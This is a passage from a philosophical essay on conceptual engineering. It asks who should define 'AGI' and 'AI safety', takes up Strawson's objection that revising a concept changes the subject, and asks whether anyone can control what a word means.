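"AGI" is an even better candidate for conceptual engineering than "AI safety", because people can agree about everything a system does and still disagree about whether it is an AGI. Proposals differ mainly over who should choose the definition and whether we need one.

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, argue that people who define AGI make political and ethical choices, often without saying so. They call intelligence a thick concept, meaning one that both describes and evaluates, like "cruel". Leaving physical tasks out of the definition implies that mental work matters more. Defining intelligence as skill at achieving goals, whatever they are, leaves out the ability to judge which goals are worth having, and so favours machines that never question their instructions.

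The people who build AI now mostly make these choices, although AGI is supposed to affect almost everyone. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want the people it would affect to take part, for example through citizens' assemblies, in which a selected group of ordinary people discusses an issue and tries to influence policy. They don't think it is enough for experts to publish their assumptions, because most people can't tell what difference other assumptions would make. They compare this to reports on climate change, where reviewers from developed countries have had far more influence than those from poorer ones.

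An assembly would be a good way to decide what we want machines to do, but not to find out whether they can do it. If its members decided that an AGI should be able to look after frail people, engineers would still have to test whether any robot could. An assembly in one country also couldn't represent everyone AGI would affect.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) proposes a framework for assessing existing definitions of AGI rather than a new definition. The framework scores a definition on five criteria, which measure how well it could settle public claims about AGI. It then audits who wrote the definition, who would gain from it, who decides whether a system meets it, whether outsiders can check, and who may change it.

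Aguilera Briones applies the framework to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under a definition based on task performance, and failed under definitions based on levels of capability, human psychological tests or efficient learning. Under an economic definition, the claim could not be settled without evidence that AI was replacing workers. But Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the scoring, and says the framework needs independent testing. The results may also soon be out of date, since GPT-6 Astra has done far better than earlier systems at learning unfamiliar games.

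The audit seems more useful than the scores. Applied to OpenAI's 2019 contract with Microsoft, it would have shown that OpenAI supplied the definition of AGI, would decide whether a system met it, and would benefit if one did. The companies' later plan for an independent panel would have solved only the problem of who decided. A government could notice such conflicts of interest without a view on what AGI really is.

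Others would rather abandon the concept. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues end their paper doubting that "AGI" is worth rescuing. In 2025 Blili-Hamelin and a larger group urged their field to pursue more specific goals instead of treating AGI as its guiding goal, arguing in part that the term creates an illusion of consensus. Researchers could follow this advice and still use the word to discuss other people's plans. A minister, for example, would find it awkward to ask OpenAI about its charter without using the term.

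All three proposals would be useful to a legislature that wanted companies to get a licence before releasing the most dangerous AI systems. The legislature would do best to leave "AGI" out of the law and list the relevant abilities, such as finding unknown weaknesses in well-protected networks, because a system could have these abilities without being an AGI on most definitions. It would still have to decide which dangers justified a licence, and a citizens' assembly could help with that. It would also have to choose someone to test the systems, and an audit like Aguilera Briones's could reveal whether the testers would gain from a particular result.

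### Does revision change the subject?

P.F. Strawson made the best-known objection to Carnap's method in 1963. He argued that someone puzzled by an everyday concept wants to understand that concept, so offering them a more exact one changes the subject. He compared this to giving a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that they wish they understood the human heart.

The objection clearly applies to some uses of "AI safety". Suppose a journalist asks whether AI safety research has made human extinction less likely, and a researcher who has adopted the Safety Conception answers that the field has had great success with biased hiring software. That may be true, but it doesn't tell the journalist whether extinction has become less likely.

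In his chapter for Burgess and colleagues, Cappelen replies that people can talk about the same topic even if they mean slightly different things. Two people who say "Jill is smart" may have slightly different standards for being smart, but we can truly report that both said Jill is smart. In the same way, he thinks people can go on talking about families or freedom after the meanings of "family" and "freedom" have changed a little.

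Cappelen's reply seems too generous, because we can report merely verbal agreements in the same way. Altman and Musk both supported Amodei's call to pace the frontier, but that doesn't show that they wanted to slow the same thing. The reply works when a change in meaning is small enough to ignore, but the change from catastrophic harms to all harms is too large to ignore. Suppose one report counted 500 AI safety researchers in 2025 using the narrow definition, and another counted 3,000 in 2026 using the broad one. Both reports would be about "AI safety researchers", but a reader might think that the number of people working to prevent a catastrophe had grown sixfold even if it hadn't grown.

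A better reply is that changing the subject does no harm if people can still ask the old question. When zoologists stopped calling whales fish, they could still talk about all the animals that live in water. If researchers adopt the Safety Conception, they should keep a clear name, such as "catastrophic AI risk", for work on catastrophes, and use the same definition when they compare one year with another. This is a reason to split the term "AI safety" as well as revise it.

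### Who controls a word?

Even if we knew what a word should mean, we might not be able to give it that meaning. Cappelen defends conceptual engineering but accepts that his doubt about whether negotiators control meanings applies to it too.

The history of "AGI" gives him some support. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues quote an account by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who was editing a book with a colleague in 2002 and needed a title. Shane Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence", and the term spread further through a series of conferences. Goertzel later learned that Mark Gubrud had used it in a 1997 article. The editors wanted a name for powerful AI with broad, human-level abilities. People adopted the phrase, but the editors couldn't stop OpenAI from defining it in economic terms or Jensen Huang from using it without a definition.

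In a note to her chapter, Haslanger says that Cappelen underestimates what social movements can do. She agrees that new laws, the contraceptive pill and economic change did much to alter what it means to be a woman. But she argues that culture mattered too, and that feminist writers helped change it by giving people new ways of thinking about gender. This history shows that people can influence concepts, though it doesn't show that they can do so quickly or predict the result.

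Plunkett and Sundell reply that the difficulty of implementing a proposal depends on the size of the change. Philosophers who doubt that anyone can implement one usually imagine changing a word's meaning throughout a language, but many proposals have a much smaller scope. Speakers at a conference, for example, can settle by negotiation how they will use a technical phrase that week.

Plunkett and Sundell add that negotiation might also help with larger changes, since some negotiators are addressing a wide audience. They mention Allison Koslow, who thinks that many small interventions can add up to a large change in a language, and Matthieu Queloz and Friedemann Bieber, who discuss changes that institutions impose, as the World Health Organization does when it classifies diseases. Queloz and Bieber doubt that such changes are desirable even when possible. If a few companies could decide what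 everyone meant by "AI safety", for example, critics could find it harder to describe what those companies were neglecting.

Much of what Harding and Kirk-Giannini want depends on a fairly small number of funders, conference organisers and managers at AI companies, so they don't need to change how everyone speaks English. For example, a conference can decide to accept papers on bias, and a company can merge two teams. People who want the public to use "AGI" more carefully face a harder task, because journalists, investors and company executives all use the term, and some of them benefit from its vagueness.

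### Engineering from the inside

*Conceptual economics Contra conceptual engineering* (2026) rejects the comparison with engineering. An engineer can take a faulty part out of a machine, repair it and put it back, but people create, reproduce, contest and police concepts through continuous work, in systems the article calls "conceptual economies". It denies that anyone can design a concept from outside such a system. On this view, philosophers who try to improve a concept are taking part in the same work as everyone else, rather than designing a concept first and implementing it later.

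A field like AI safety maintains its boundaries through reviewers who reject papers that seem to belong elsewhere, teachers who choose which readings to assign, and foundations that tell applicants what they will fund. A better definition in a philosophy journal would have little effect if none of them changed what they did.

But conceptual engineers can revise concepts without standing outside all our practices. Otto Neurath, a friend of Carnap's, compared improving our knowledge to rebuilding a ship at sea. Harding and Kirk-Giannini start from projects that researchers already recognise as AI safety, and ask what these have in common. They then use other concepts, such as harm, to criticise the field's boundaries. They could be wrong about harm too, and someone might later persuade them to revise that concept.

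We can still draw from the objection a better way to tell whether a proposal has succeeded. If funders and conference organisers announced that they had adopted the Safety Conception, this would show at most that their manifest concept had changed. To find out whether their operative concept had also changed, we would have to compare the grants they awarded and the papers they accepted before and after the announcement. We would also have to check whether applicants had started doing different research or were only describing the same research in new words.
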